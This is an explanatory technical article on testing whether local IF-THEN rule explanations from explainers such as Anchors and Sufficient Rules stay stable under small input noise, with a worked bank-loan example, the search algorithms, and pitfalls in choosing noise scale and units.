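# Testing whether local rule-based explanations stay the same when the input changes slightly

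## What the stability test asks

The stability test checks whether a local rule-based explanation stays the same when the input undergoes small random changes. Such an explanation accounts for one prediction of a machine-learning model with an IF-THEN rule that the input satisfies. The programs that produce these rules, called explainers, usually work from outside the model, collecting its predictions on many inputs and looking for a short rule that fits them. Much of the interest in these explanations comes from lending, hiring and similar settings, where a person may want a reason for an unfavorable prediction.

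Suppose a bank's model sorts loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". One applicant is 24, has a recorded monthly income of €1,480, started the current job eight months ago and wants to borrow €9,000. The model outputs "refuse", and the explainer returns Rule A: IF income is at most €1,500 AND age is at most 25, THEN refuse. The next day a clerk corrects the income to €1,482. The model still outputs "refuse", with almost the same score, but the explainer now returns a rule with entirely different conditions, Rule B: IF the loan is above €8,000 AND time in the current job is under one year, THEN refuse.

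Rules A and B are both local rules, which are IF-THEN statements that the input satisfies and that the explainer returns to explain the model's prediction on that input. A condition, such as "age at most 25", is the part of a rule that restricts a single feature. Rule size is the number of features a rule restricts, so both rules have size 2. An interval counts as one restriction, even though it has two endpoints. For example, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a rule for Lending Club loans that predicts a good loan when the borrower's FICO credit score is between 649 and 699 and the amount is between $5,400 and $10,000. This rule contains four numbers but has size 2 because it restricts only two features. An empty rule restricts no features, so it has size 0 and holds for every input.

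Two more quantities describe how a rule fits the model, and both depend on a stated distribution of inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs that satisfy the rule. Precision is the share of those inputs that get the same prediction as the explained one. Write f for the model, x for the explained input and z for a random input from the chosen distribution:

coverage(R) = P(z satisfies R)

precision(R) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies R)

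For the bank, let the distribution be 1,000 past applications with equal weight, of which the model refuses 400.

| Rule | Size | Applications that satisfy it | Refusals among them | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (income, age) | 2 | 200 | 190 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Rule B (loan, time in job) | 2 | 120 | 114 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Empty rule | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The figures would change, perhaps a lot, with a different thousand applications. A rule that is precise among salaried applicants may be imprecise among students.

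Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced the explainer Anchors, prefer the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision passes a threshold (0.95 in their examples). By that standard, Rule A is better on both days. But finding the best rule exactly is intractable, so Anchors searches by sampling and could stop at Rule B.

Both rules hold for the applicant at €1,480 and at €1,482, and both have high precision, so checking precision alone would not reveal the switch. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a property called sufficiency, which for Anchors is the same as precision. Sufficiency requires that any input satisfying another input's rule get the same prediction as that other input. It explicitly allows the explainer to give the two inputs different rules, so an explainer can score perfectly on sufficiency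 and still give every neighbouring input a new rule.

### Input stability and three properties close to it

Input stability is the degree to which an explainer returns the same or similar rules for an input and its noisy copies. A noisy copy is made by adding random Gaussian noise to the input's feature values. Researchers disagree on how similar the explanations must be. Amoukou and Brunel (2021) introduce Sufficient Rules, a rival to Anchors, in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, and say that "nearby observations must have the same explanations". Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, ask only that similar inputs not get substantially different explanations.

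The second version is more practical, but it needs a measure of difference. For explanations that give each feature a numerical score, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the scores by the change in the input and search a small neighbourhood for the largest ratio, which measures the worst case. Testing with random noise measures typical behaviour instead. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) also measures typical behaviour, using a reliability index that averages over small, non-adversarial changes. Rules can't be subtracted from one another as scores can, so a test for rules has to compare their sizes, features and conditions.

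Three other properties are easy to confuse with input stability.

| Property | What changes | What stays fixed | The comparison at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input stability | The input, slightly | Model, data, explainer settings | Rule at €1,480 and rule at €1,482 |
| Agreement between re-runs | Only the explainer's random draws | Input, model, data, settings | Two rules for the same €1,480 record |
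| Agreement after a model or data change | The model or its data | Input and explainer settings | Rules before and after the bank retrains its model |
| Robustness of the prediction | The input, slightly | Model | "Refuse" at €1,480 and the output at €1,482 |

Re-runs matter because many explainers draw random samples. If the clerk had run the explainer again without correcting anything, Rule B might still have appeared. Amoukou and Brunel found that Anchors returned different rules for the same record even with the noise set to zero. Re-run disagreement is the amount by which rules differ across runs on an unchanged input, and a tester who doesn't measure it will wrongly attribute that variation to the noise. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explanation methods, distinguishes "consistency" (identical inputs get identical explanations)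 from "continuity" (similar inputs get similar explanations).

A stability test must keep the model fixed. If the bank retrains on this year's defaults, the new model may refuse the same applicant for new reasons, and a new rule would be correct. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses "stability" when the input changes slightly and the model, data distribution and algorithm stay fixed, and "robustness" when one of those three changes and the input stays fixed. Lowering the precision threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 between runs would fall under robustness and would spoil a stability test. Sengupta and colleagues also have separate axioms for input noise, model updates and data shifts, and another for redundant features, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

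How robust the prediction is depends only on the model. If a difference of two euros turns "refuse" into "grant", a rule that ends in "refuse" can no longer explain the output, and the explainer has to return something else. Testers account for such changes in different ways. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on networked devices, uses 100 observations, half benign and half attacks, and generates ten candidate changes for each. It keeps a candidate only if the predicted class stays the same and the confidence stays similar. Amoukou and Brunel instead chose noise that they describe as too small to change the prediction. One of the measures surveyed in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output.

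An explanation can change even when the prediction stays almost the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for a small change to a photograph of a dog that would alter the explanation most. The image classifier gave the breed a probability of 0.7308 for one version and 0.7307 for the other, but the maps of important pixels differed markedly. They deliberately looked for a bad case, and the explanations were pixel maps rather than rules, but the loan example has the same structure.

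Papers in this literature define the same terms differently, so comparing their results requires checking the definitions first. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use "robustness" to mean input stability, which Günther and colleagues specifically exclude from that term. In the 361-paper review, "consistency" means agreement on identical inputs, but Dasgupta and colleagues use it to mean that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. This property runs from explanation to prediction, the opposite direction from input stability, and an explainer can have either one without the other.

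### Why a stable rule is worth having

An applicant who receives Rule A may wait for a pay rise, while one who receives Rule B may ask for a smaller loan. Suppose the first applicant gets the rise and returns with an income of €1,550. Rule A no longer applies, but Rule B still does, and the model refuses 95% of past applications that satisfy Rule B. Rule A was a true explanation, but the applicant drew poor advice from it. A local rule gives conditions under which the prediction tends to hold and doesn't describe what happens outside them, but few applicants will read it that way. Amoukou and Brunel point out that an input can have several minimal sets of features, each sufficient for the prediction, and that these sets may differ a great deal. Instability can reveal that an input has several such sets.

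People also apply a rule to cases other than the one it explains. The main appeal of Anchors is that a person can see exactly where a rule applies. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people given these rules predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people given feature weights. A loan officer who has seen Rule A will apply it to the next young applicant on a low income. The rule still has a precision of 0.95 for that applicant, so the officer will usually predict the output correctly. But the officer cannot safely infer that the model is responding to income and age in this part of the data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue more generally that an explanation that is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it, and that only then can anyone use it as a stand-in for the model there.

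A mathematical result from Günther and colleagues gives this some support. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. For models whose output is a smooth function with a bounded slope, the slope at one point is uninformative because the function could bend sharply just beside it. The slope becomes informative if it is also guaranteed to vary only slowly within a known radius. The proof covers slopes, not rules, and it relies on a guarantee over the whole neighbourhood, which no finite set of noisy copies can supply. Still, it shows how stability can provide information about a model that the explanation alone does not.

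### When the rule ought to change

The main reservation about the test is that the basis for the model's output may really differ between two nearby inputs. *ExSum* (2022), a work on how people generalise from local explanations, states that "Robustness generally conflicts with correctness" and gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether one feature is above or below 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, and the model may use entirely different features for each. A correct explainer should then report different explanations.

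Requiring an unchanged prediction does not remove the difficulty, since both branches can end in "refuse". Amoukou and Brunel require identical explanations for nearby observations, but one of the synthetic benchmarks in the same paper illustrates the problem. Its output is X1 + X2 when a fifth feature, X5, is negative, and X3 + X4 when X5 is positive. For an input with X1 = 2, X2 = 3, X3 = 1 and X4 = 4, the output is 5 on either side of zero, but the features that produce it change as X5 crosses zero, so an explainer that kept the same rule would be stable but wrong.

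Requiring identical rules is therefore too strict as a general principle. How far to relax the requirement depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model wants an exact trace from output to input, including any erratic parts. Someone trying to understand what is being modelled wants the aspects the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood, and could reasonably ask for explanations that are more stable than the model. The bank's applicant is somewhere in between. If the model really does change its grounds for refusal at €1,481, that is worth knowing, and the fault is in the model. If it does not, the explainer has given one of several available reasons more or less by accident. The two-euro example looks the same in both cases, so counting changed rules is only the first step in finding the cause. A perfect score also calls for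 caution, because an explainer that returned the empty rule for every input would get one.

### The test in five steps

The procedure below follows an experiment by Amoukou and Brunel. They took 100 observations from each of three datasets and made 50 noisy copies of each observation. Including the rules for the originals, each explainer produces 5,100 explanations per dataset at a single noise scale.

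1. **Choose observations:** select a set of inputs to explain, preferably from data that played no part in training the model.
2. **Draw noisy copies:** add independent Gaussian noise with variance ε, the noise scale, to the feature values of each observation, and do this many times.
3. **Explain each copy:** run the explainer on the original and on every copy, with the model, the reference data and the settings unchanged.
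4. **Compare the rules:** measure how far the rules for the copies differ from the original's rule and from one another, in size and in the features and conditions they contain.
5. **Repeat at other noise scales:** run the comparison again with smaller and larger ε, including ε = 0, where any remaining difference comes from the explainer's own randomness.

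## How Anchors and Sufficient Rules find a rule, and where it can change

To interpret a changed rule, a tester has to know how the explainer found it. Anchors runs a new randomised search for every input. The Sufficient Rules method fits a random forest once and then derives each rule from it. The same noisy copy of an input can therefore change one method's rule but not the other's.

### How Anchors builds a rule

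On tabular data, Anchors first divides each continuous feature into bins. In Alibi, a software library from Seldon that includes a version of Anchors, the default bin edges are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, according to Seldon's *anchor tabular*. If the edges for the bank's income feature are €1,500, €2,100 and €3,200, every condition on income must begin or end at one of these values. This is why Rule A has a limit of €1,500 rather than one closer to the applicant's €1,480.

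To estimate the precision of a rule, Anchors draws random inputs that satisfy it and queries the model on each. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues hold the rule's conditions fixed and take the rest of the row, as a whole, from a validation dataset. The search then tries to solve this problem:

maximise coverage(R) subject to P(precision(R) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

τ is the precision threshold, again 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk of misjudging whether the rule meets it, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.05. The outer probability is needed because Anchors only estimates the rule's precision.

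The search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round, it forms candidates by extending every rule it has kept with each condition that the input satisfies. It then keeps the B candidates with the highest estimated precision, a strategy known as beam search (B is 10 in the original experiments). Whenever a candidate passes the threshold, the search stores it if it has higher coverage than the best passing rule so far. It also drops any candidate with lower coverage than the stored rule, since adding conditions cannot increase coverage. When no candidates remain, it returns the stored rule. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a simpler greedy version that keeps one rule at a time, but it cannot undo a poor early choice.

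Most of the cost lies in estimating precision, because every sampled input requires a query to the model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, report that a single explanation can take several hours in some settings. Anchors therefore rations its samples by treating the candidates as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull is one sampled input, which pays out if the prediction stays the same. The procedure for choosing which machine to pull, KL-LUCB, comes from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It puts a confidence interval around each estimated precision and looks at two candidates at a time: R, which has the highest estimate, and R′, the rival with the highest upper bound. It draws more samples for both until

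upper bound(R′) − lower bound(R) ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance, set to 0.1 by Ribeiro and colleagues. If R* is the candidate with the highest true precision, the procedure guarantees that

P(precision(R) ≥ precision(R*) − γ) ≥ 1 − δ

So the chosen candidate may not be the best one, but it is probably not much worse. If its confidence interval still contains τ, Anchors keeps sampling until the whole interval is above or below τ.

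A tolerance of 0.1 leaves a lot of room. Take the bank's 1,000 past applications as the sampling distribution again, and suppose that the first round has these four candidates:

| Candidate | Applications that satisfy it | Refusals among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at most €1,500 | 250 | 210 | 0.84 |
| Age at most 25 | 250 | 205 | 0.82 |
| Under one year in current job | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
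| Loan above €8,000 | 250 | 195 | 0.78 |

All four candidates lie within 0.1 of the best, so the greedy version would meet its guarantee whichever one it picked. It can reach Rule A by starting from income and adding age, or Rule B by starting from time in the job and adding the loan amount. A beam of ten keeps all four candidates and can find both rules, of which Rule A has the better coverage. But both rules have a precision of exactly 0.95, which is the threshold, so whether each one passes depends on which samples are drawn. If Rule A fails the check and Rule B passes, Anchors returns Rule B.

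### Where an Anchors rule can change

With fixed bins, the only facts tabular Anchors uses about the explained input are its prediction and the bins its values fall into. According to Alibi's guide to Anchors, sampling keeps features in the candidate rule in the same category or bin and takes the other features from the training set. Two inputs with the same bins and the same prediction therefore give the same search problem, with the same candidates and the same true precisions. The bank's correction from €1,480 to €1,482 crosses no bin edge, so if the bank's explainer was Anchors, the switch from Rule A to Rule B must have come from the explainer's randomness rather than the correction.

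If the income were instead corrected to €1,510, the applicant would no longer satisfy "income at most €1,500", so the search could not return Rule A, however precise the rule was. How often noise moves a value across an edge depends on the noise scale and on how close the value is to the edge.

This argument does not apply to text or images, where Anchors generates its samples by altering the input being explained, so any change to the input also changes the samples.

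Sampling error can change a rule even when the input stays the same. Alibi draws samples in batches of 100 by default. With 100 samples, the precision estimate for a rule whose true precision is 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a rule near the precision threshold may pass in one run and receive an extra condition in the next. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a rival explainer and compares it with Anchors on 100 test inputs, also found that a higher threshold gave longer Anchors rules with lower coverage.

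Near-ties between candidates make the rule more likely to change. If two candidates have true precisions of 0.95 and 0.94, and each is estimated from 100 samples, the weaker one gets the higher estimate in roughly 38% of runs. The bandit procedure doesn't need to sample until it can separate them, because the difference is much smaller than the tolerance. The order matters most for the last place in the beam, because the search drops the losing candidate and every rule it could have built from it. Coverage is also an estimate, but Alibi bases it on 10,000 samples by default, so only rules with very similar coverage are likely to change places. In an exact tie the choice is arbitrary, and Yu and colleagues include it in their version of the search as a step called "ChooseAny".

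Amoukou and Brunel tested Anchors on a standard dataset of two interlocking half-moons, with coordinates X1 and X2, to which they added 100 random features. Only the first of these, Z1, affected the label, which flipped when Z1 was positive. They then explained two points whose moon coordinates differed by at most 0.05. Both rules had five conditions, including one on X1 and the condition Z1 > 0.01. The first rule also restricted Z9, Z32 and Z44, and the second restricted X2, Z28 and Z45. Every Z feature in the rules except Z1 was irrelevant, and no irrelevant feature appeared in both rules. Amoukou and Brunel present this as instability between neighbours, but they also remark that Anchors was very sensitive to the random seed. With only one rule for each point, the effect of changing the input can't be separated from the effect of the seed.

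Inputs near the model's decision boundary tend to get long rules. In a census data example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model predicted a salary above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57, and the rule needed conditions on nine of the twelve features. Such a rule is fragile under noise because each continuous feature it restricts adds a threshold that a noisy copy can cross.

Coarse bins can also prevent the search from finding a valid rule near the boundary. In the original formulation, the search can always fall back on a rule that matches the input exactly, which is precise but nearly useless. When rules can only fix bins instead of exact values, even a rule that uses every feature may cover inputs with different predictions and miss the precision threshold. Alibi then returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that failed. A tester who compares rules without checking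 their reported precision will mix these failed rules with valid ones.

In some newer versions of Anchors, a rule can also depend on earlier explanations. To save time, Yu and colleagues store an unfinished rule for each input and start from it when a similar input arrives. When they explained Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, this made Anchors 8.74 times faster and cut the number of samples by 87%. In a stability test, though, the searches for the noisy copies would probably start from the rule stored for the original. The rules might agree more often just because the searches began in the same place, so a tester would have to clear the stored rules between runs.

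### What the analysis of Anchors for text proves

The only detailed theory of these effects concerns text. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) analyses the version of Anchors in which a rule is a set of words that must stay in the document. Anchors estimates the precision of such a set by replacing each of the other words, independently with probability 1/2, with a placeholder and querying the model on the result. The default implementation looks for a short rule rather than maximising coverage directly.

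Because the real search is hard to analyse, Lopardo and colleagues study an exhaustive version that examines every possible set of words. It works as follows:

1. Keep all sets whose precision is at least τ.
2. Among these, keep the shortest.
3. Among the shortest, keep those with the highest precision.
4. If several remain, draw one at random.

Their stability result says when a small error in the precision values leaves the outcome unchanged. Let α = 1 − τ, let p be the true precision function and let A* be the set that the exhaustive version returns when it uses p. Suppose that two conditions hold:

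- p(A*) ≥ 1 − α/4
- p(A) ≤ 1 − 3α/4 for every other set A that survives step 2

The exhaustive version still returns A* when another function q replaces p, provided that q differs from p by at most Δ on every set of words, with Δ < α/4, and the threshold rises from τ to τ + Δ.

With τ = 0.95, the chosen set A* needs a precision of at least 0.9875, its equally short rivals can have at most 0.9625, and the error must stay below 0.0125. These conditions guarantee that A* is also chosen under q. Any set that passes the raised threshold under q also passes the original one under p, so no new, shorter set can qualify. A* still passes under q because its precision was well above the threshold. Its rivals cannot overtake it because they trail by at least α/2, and the two errors are each less than α/4. Without the raised threshold, a shorter set with precision just below 0.95 could pass because of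 error alone and replace A*.

A second result shows that sampling can make the error this small. If the document has b words and the exhaustive version draws n samples for each set, then

P(every estimate is within Δ of the true precision) ≥ 1 − 2^(b+1) · exp(−2nΔ²)

The restaurant reviews in their experiments averaged 11 words. For a review of that length, an error of at most 0.0125 and a 5% risk of failure, the formula requires about 36,000 samples for each of 2,047 sets of words, or about 74 million model queries. The bound is conservative, so fewer samples would often be enough, but the default search uses far fewer than the formula requires.

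These two results concern re-run disagreement more than input stability, because they compare two precision functions for the same document. A stability test changes the document, and one extra word can then change the rule, even in the exhaustive version of Anchors with exact precision values. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for a model that calls a review positive when it contains both "very" and "good". Suppose a review contains "good" once and "very" four times. The random replacements remove every "very" with probability 1/16, or about 0.06, so the precision of "good" alone is below the required 0.95 and Anchors returns both words. A fifth "very" lowers that probability to about 0.03, so Anchors returns only "good", although the model still requires "very".

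The results also largely do not cover the default search, which examines only a fraction of the possible sets. It skips step 3, so several equally short sets may pass, and it then chooses among them at random. Lopardo and colleagues compared its rules with those of the exhaustive version with sampled precisions, using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. On restaurant reviews, the average similarity was between 0.87 and 1.00, depending on the model. On Yelp reviews, which averaged 133 words, it fell as low as 0.68 for one model, and the same document could produce quite different rules from run to run.

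The exhaustive version with exact precision never includes words that the model ignores, but the default search can include them. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero in a logistic model and ran the default search 100 times on one document. Four of the ten most frequent rules contained "indie".

The default search produces less predictable rules when the model is confident. For linear models, the theory predicts that the rule will contain the words with the largest coefficients, weighted by how rare each word is in the collection. The similarity between predicted and actual rules averaged only 0.35 on all positive Yelp reviews, but 0.80 on those to which the model gave a probability below 0.75. When the model is very confident, many different short rules pass the threshold, and the search picks one more or less at random. The rule can therefore be very unstable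 for an input far from the decision boundary, even when the prediction is very robust.

Lopardo and colleagues leave tabular data to future work. The stability result requires a clear gap between the returned rule and the other candidate rules. The same reasoning should apply to tabular data, but the exact constants can't be transferred.

### How a Sufficient Rule comes about

Amoukou and Brunel start from a different quantity, the same decision probability or SDP. Choose a subset S of the features, hold those features at the values they have in the explained input x, and let all the others vary as they do in the data. The SDP is the probability that the output stays the same. Write X_S for the chosen features of a random input, x_S for their values in x, Y for the output and y for the output being explained. For classification:

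SDP_S(y; x) = P(Y = y, given that X_S = x_S)

With S = {income, age}, the SDP for the bank's applicant is the share of refusals among people aged 24 with an income of €1,480. In regression, an exact match would be too much to ask, so the output only has to stay within a distance √t of y:

SDP_S(y; x, t) = P((Y − y)² ≤ t, given that X_S = x_S)

Amoukou and Brunel say t is the method's hardest setting to choose. They recommend adapting it to each input so that the permitted range covers a fixed share, such as 90%, of the outputs expected for that input.

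A set S is a sufficient explanation if its SDP is at least π and no smaller subset of S reaches that level. Amoukou and Brunel suggest π = 0.9. The method looks for a minimal sufficient explanation, which is one with the fewest features, though an input can have several. It then widens the fixed values into intervals. The Sufficient Rule is the largest box on the features in S that contains x_S and has an SDP of at least π at every point.

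Computing the SDP exactly is intractable even for very simple models, so the method estimates it with a random forest. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. Each tree splits the data repeatedly on single features, and the final regions are its leaves, or cells. To predict the output for a new input, the forest finds the input's cell in each tree, averages the outputs of the training rows in that cell, and then averages the results over all the trees.

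The SDP needs a prediction from the features in S alone. Amoukou and Brunel get one from a projected forest, which uses the existing trees but ignores splits on features outside S. Suppose a tree splits first on income, then on the loan amount and then on age, and S contains only income and age. The procedure follows the applicant's branch at the income split and both branches at the loan split. At the age splits below, which may have different cut-off values, it again follows only the applicant's branch. The prediction uses the training rows that fall on the applicant's side of every income and age split along the way, whatever their loan amounts. To avoid averaging over a handful of rows, the procedure stops going down a tree when too few remain.

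Each tree now has a group of matching rows, and the forest turns these into a weight w_i for every training row i, averaged over the trees. The estimated SDP for classification is the total weight of the rows with the same output:

estimated SDP = Σ w_i(x_S) · 1[Y_i = y]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For regression, the same weights give an estimate of the whole distribution of outputs, from which the method reads off the share between y − √t and y + √t. *Local and Regional Counterfactual Rules* (2022) reuses this estimator for rules about how to change a prediction, by adding up the weight of the rows whose outputs lie in a desired range.

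Amoukou and Brunel prove that the estimated distribution converges to the true one as the training data grow, provided, among other things, that the outputs vary less and less within each cell and that every leaf keeps enough rows. The proof gives no bound on the error of a particular forest, and the forests in their main experiments had only 20 trees.

Trying every subset of features would take too long, since one of the datasets has 27 features and therefore about 134 million subsets. The method first picks the ten features on which the forest splits most often, which leaves 1,024 subsets. This choice depends on the forest and not on the input being explained, so the ten features are the same for an input and all its noisy copies. A feature outside the ten therefore can't appear in the rule for one copy and be missing from the rule for another.

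### What happens when an input changes cell

The projected forest uses x_S only to decide which side of each split the input lies on. Two inputs on the same sides of all the splits on S match the same training rows in every tree, so they receive the same weights and the same estimated SDP. The set of such points is a box, the intersection of the input's cells from all the trees. The method starts from this box and merges it with neighbouring boxes whose estimated SDP is also at least π, as long as the result is still a box. The forest's splits provide the edges, so the method needs no bins chosen in advance. These splits tend to fall where the output changes, whereas Anchors by default takes its edges from the percentiles of each feature, regardless of the model.

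When a noisy copy crosses a split, its matching rows change in at least one tree. Each tree contributes a value between 0 and 1 to the average, so in a forest of 20 trees a change in one tree can move the estimated SDP by at most 0.05. With π = 0.9, a set of features with an estimate of 0.97 survives any single change of this kind, while one at 0.91 may not. Trees trained on similar data often split at similar values, however, so a copy may cross the edges of several trees at once. The consequences for the rule depend on which estimates end up on the other side of π:

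| After the copy has crossed | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| S is still sufficient, and merging leads to the same box | None |
| S is still sufficient, but merging leads to another box | Same features, different endpoints |
| The estimate for S has fallen below π | Different features, possibly more of them |
| A smaller set has risen to π or above | A shorter rule |

The case in the second row can occur even if both inputs lie in the original box. Suppose the points with a sufficient SDP form an L shape. A point in the corner lies in both arms and gets the larger one as its rule. A neighbour just outside the larger arm gets the smaller arm. A third point further along the smaller arm has the same rule as this neighbour, not the corner point's rule, although all three points lie close together in the same region.

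The corner point satisfies its neighbour's rule as well, but the method prefers the larger box when one is available.

In regression, a rule's endpoints often have to move with the input. In the synthetic benchmark whose output is X3 + X4 when X5 is positive, Amoukou and Brunel explain a point with X3 = −3.64, X4 = −4.41 and X5 = 0.68. The Sufficient Rule requires X5 > 0, X4 between −4.45 and −4.06, and X3 between −3.67 and −3.58. The rule describes the model well, since X3 and X4 must stay near their values to keep the sum about the same. But a noisy copy with X3 only 0.07 higher falls outside the rule's ranges and needs new endpoints, even though the model computes its output in the same way.

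The procedure draws no more random samples after growing the forest. Running it again on an unchanged input should therefore return the same rule, unless the program chooses at random between equally small sets. Growing the forest is itself random, so a tester has to fit it once and use that same forest for the original input and all the copies.

### An average over the box or a level at every point

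Both methods return a box of feature values, but they promise different things about it. For a box L on the features S, with Q as the sampling distribution, Anchors requires that

P_Q(f(X) = y, given that X_S is in L) ≥ τ

A Sufficient Rule requires that

P(Y = y, given that X_S = z_S) ≥ π for every point z_S in L

The first requirement is on an average over the box under Q, while the second has to hold at each point under the distribution of the data. If both used the same distribution and threshold, any box that met the second would also meet the first, because an average of values that are all at least π is at least π, but a box that met the first would not necessarily meet the second.

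Rule A shows why. Suppose that the past applications it covers fall into two income bands and that the share of refusals is the same at every point within a band:

| Applicants aged 25 or under | Applications | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income below €1,400 | 180 | 178 | 0.99 |
| Income from €1,400 to €1,500 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Whole box | 200 | 190 | 0.95 |

The box reaches an average of 0.95, the level Anchors requires. It fails as a Sufficient Rule, even at π = 0.9, because the SDP is only 0.60 in the upper band, which includes the applicant with €1,480. Rule A is precise because of applicants with lower incomes. For applicants like this one, income and age leave the outcome fairly uncertain, so a Sufficient Rule would also have to use other features, perhaps the loan amount.

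The stricter requirement does not always make rules more stable. For example, suppose two applicants are both aged 24, with incomes of €1,395 and €1,405. Anchors can give both of them Rule A, since no bin edge lies between them. The first can also have a Sufficient Rule on income and age alone, with an upper income limit of €1,400, but the second cannot. The Sufficient Rules differ because the model treats the two income bands differently. The Anchors rule does not show this difference because it averages over both bands.

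In practice the contrast is less sharp, because the forest also averages within its cells. If no tree splits near €1,400, the upper and lower bands share a cell, the estimated SDP is 0.95 throughout, and Rule A passes both tests. The guarantee about every point applies to the estimated SDP, which can't distinguish between points in the same cell.

The rule also depends on the sampling distribution. Amoukou and Brunel criticise Anchors for sampling as if the features were independent. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues is a little better, since it takes all the unrestricted features from the same row and so preserves the relationships among them. But it still breaks the link between those features and the ones in the rule. If sampling keeps "age at most 25" fixed and takes the rest from an older applicant's row, the model may be given a 24-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Its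 predictions for such cases count towards the rule's precision, although no real applicant resembles them.

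## Drawing the noisy copies

To make a noisy copy x̃ of an input x, the tester adds a random number to each feature:

x̃ = x + δ, with δ drawn from N(0, εI)

N(0, εI) is a normal distribution over all p features. Its mean is zero, so the copies centre on the original. Its covariance matrix is ε times the identity matrix I, so the noise has the same variance in every feature and is independent across features. The tester draws a new δ for every copy. The formula doesn't account for the units of the features, columns that can't hold fractions, or copies that get a different prediction, and each of these can change the result a good deal.

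### Variance or standard deviation

In the formula, ε is a variance, but most random-number functions expect a standard deviation. NumPy's `normal`, for example, takes the standard deviation, while its `multivariate_normal` takes the covariance matrix. Code that passes ε to `normal` therefore runs a different test. The table uses the three noise scales that Amoukou and Brunel chose.

| ε | Standard deviation if ε is the variance | Standard deviation if the code passes ε directly | Noise too small by a factor of |
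|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 32 |

The faulty run at ε = 0.1 is the correct run at ε = 0.01, so nothing about its output looks wrong.

Published descriptions often don't make clear whether the noise figure is a standard deviation or a variance. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives its noise as N(x, 0.05). The 0.05 could be the standard deviation or the variance, in which case the standard deviation would be 0.224. A standard deviation of 0.05 is more likely, since the paper also lists a "std" of 0.05 for two of its explainers. *OpenXAI* (2022), a software benchmark for explanation methods, avoids the problem by calling its setting `perturbation_std`. The simplest safeguard is to measure the standard deviation of the copies after drawing them and report it.

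### How far a copy moves

Noise that looks small in each feature adds up over many features. The squared length of δ is the sum of p squared terms, each with expected value ε, so

E‖δ‖² = pε

With 14 features and ε = 0.1, the mean squared distance is 1.4, so a copy typically lies about 1.2 from the original. With 27 features, the distance is about 1.6. The distance varies little from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 in both cases. The copies therefore form a shell around the original, and with 14 features only about one in 3,000 lands within 0.5 of it.

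More features also mean more chances for a value to cross a threshold. Suppose each of the 14 values lies 0.5 from its nearest bin edge. At ε = 0.1, a given value crosses its edge in 5.7% of copies, but at least one of the 14 crosses in 56% of them. A tester who compares datasets with different numbers of features, p, can keep ε the same, which disturbs every feature equally, or set ε = r²/p, which gives every copy the same typical distance r. Neither option is the natural choice, so the report of a test should state p next to ε.

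### Choosing the units

How much a given ε changes a feature depends on the feature's unit. If the bank records income in euros, ε = 0.1 moves it by about 32 cents, which is too little to test anything. If it records time in the current job in years, the same ε moves it by almost four months. The applicant with eight months in the job would then pass the one-year mark in 15% of copies and no longer satisfy Rule B. If the bank recorded that time in months, practically no copy would pass the mark.

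The usual remedy is to standardise the features, dividing each by its standard deviation in the data, before adding the noise. If incomes at the bank have a standard deviation of €800, ε = 0.1 moves income by about €250, and ε = 0.001 by about €25. Even €25 is more than ten times the clerk's €2 correction, which would correspond to an ε of about 0.000006. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used much larger noise, drawn from a standard normal distribution. On standardised features, this moves each one by about one standard deviation, so the copies are hardly close to the original any more.

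Some datasets come with features already scaled to run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.316 covers about a third of that range. If a feature's values are spread evenly over the range, their standard deviation is 0.289, which is smaller than that of the noise. When a feature's value is 0, half of its noisy copies fall below the minimum. Amoukou and Brunel say they add the noise to "the values of the features" and don't mention rescaling, so their ε is hard to reuse on another dataset.

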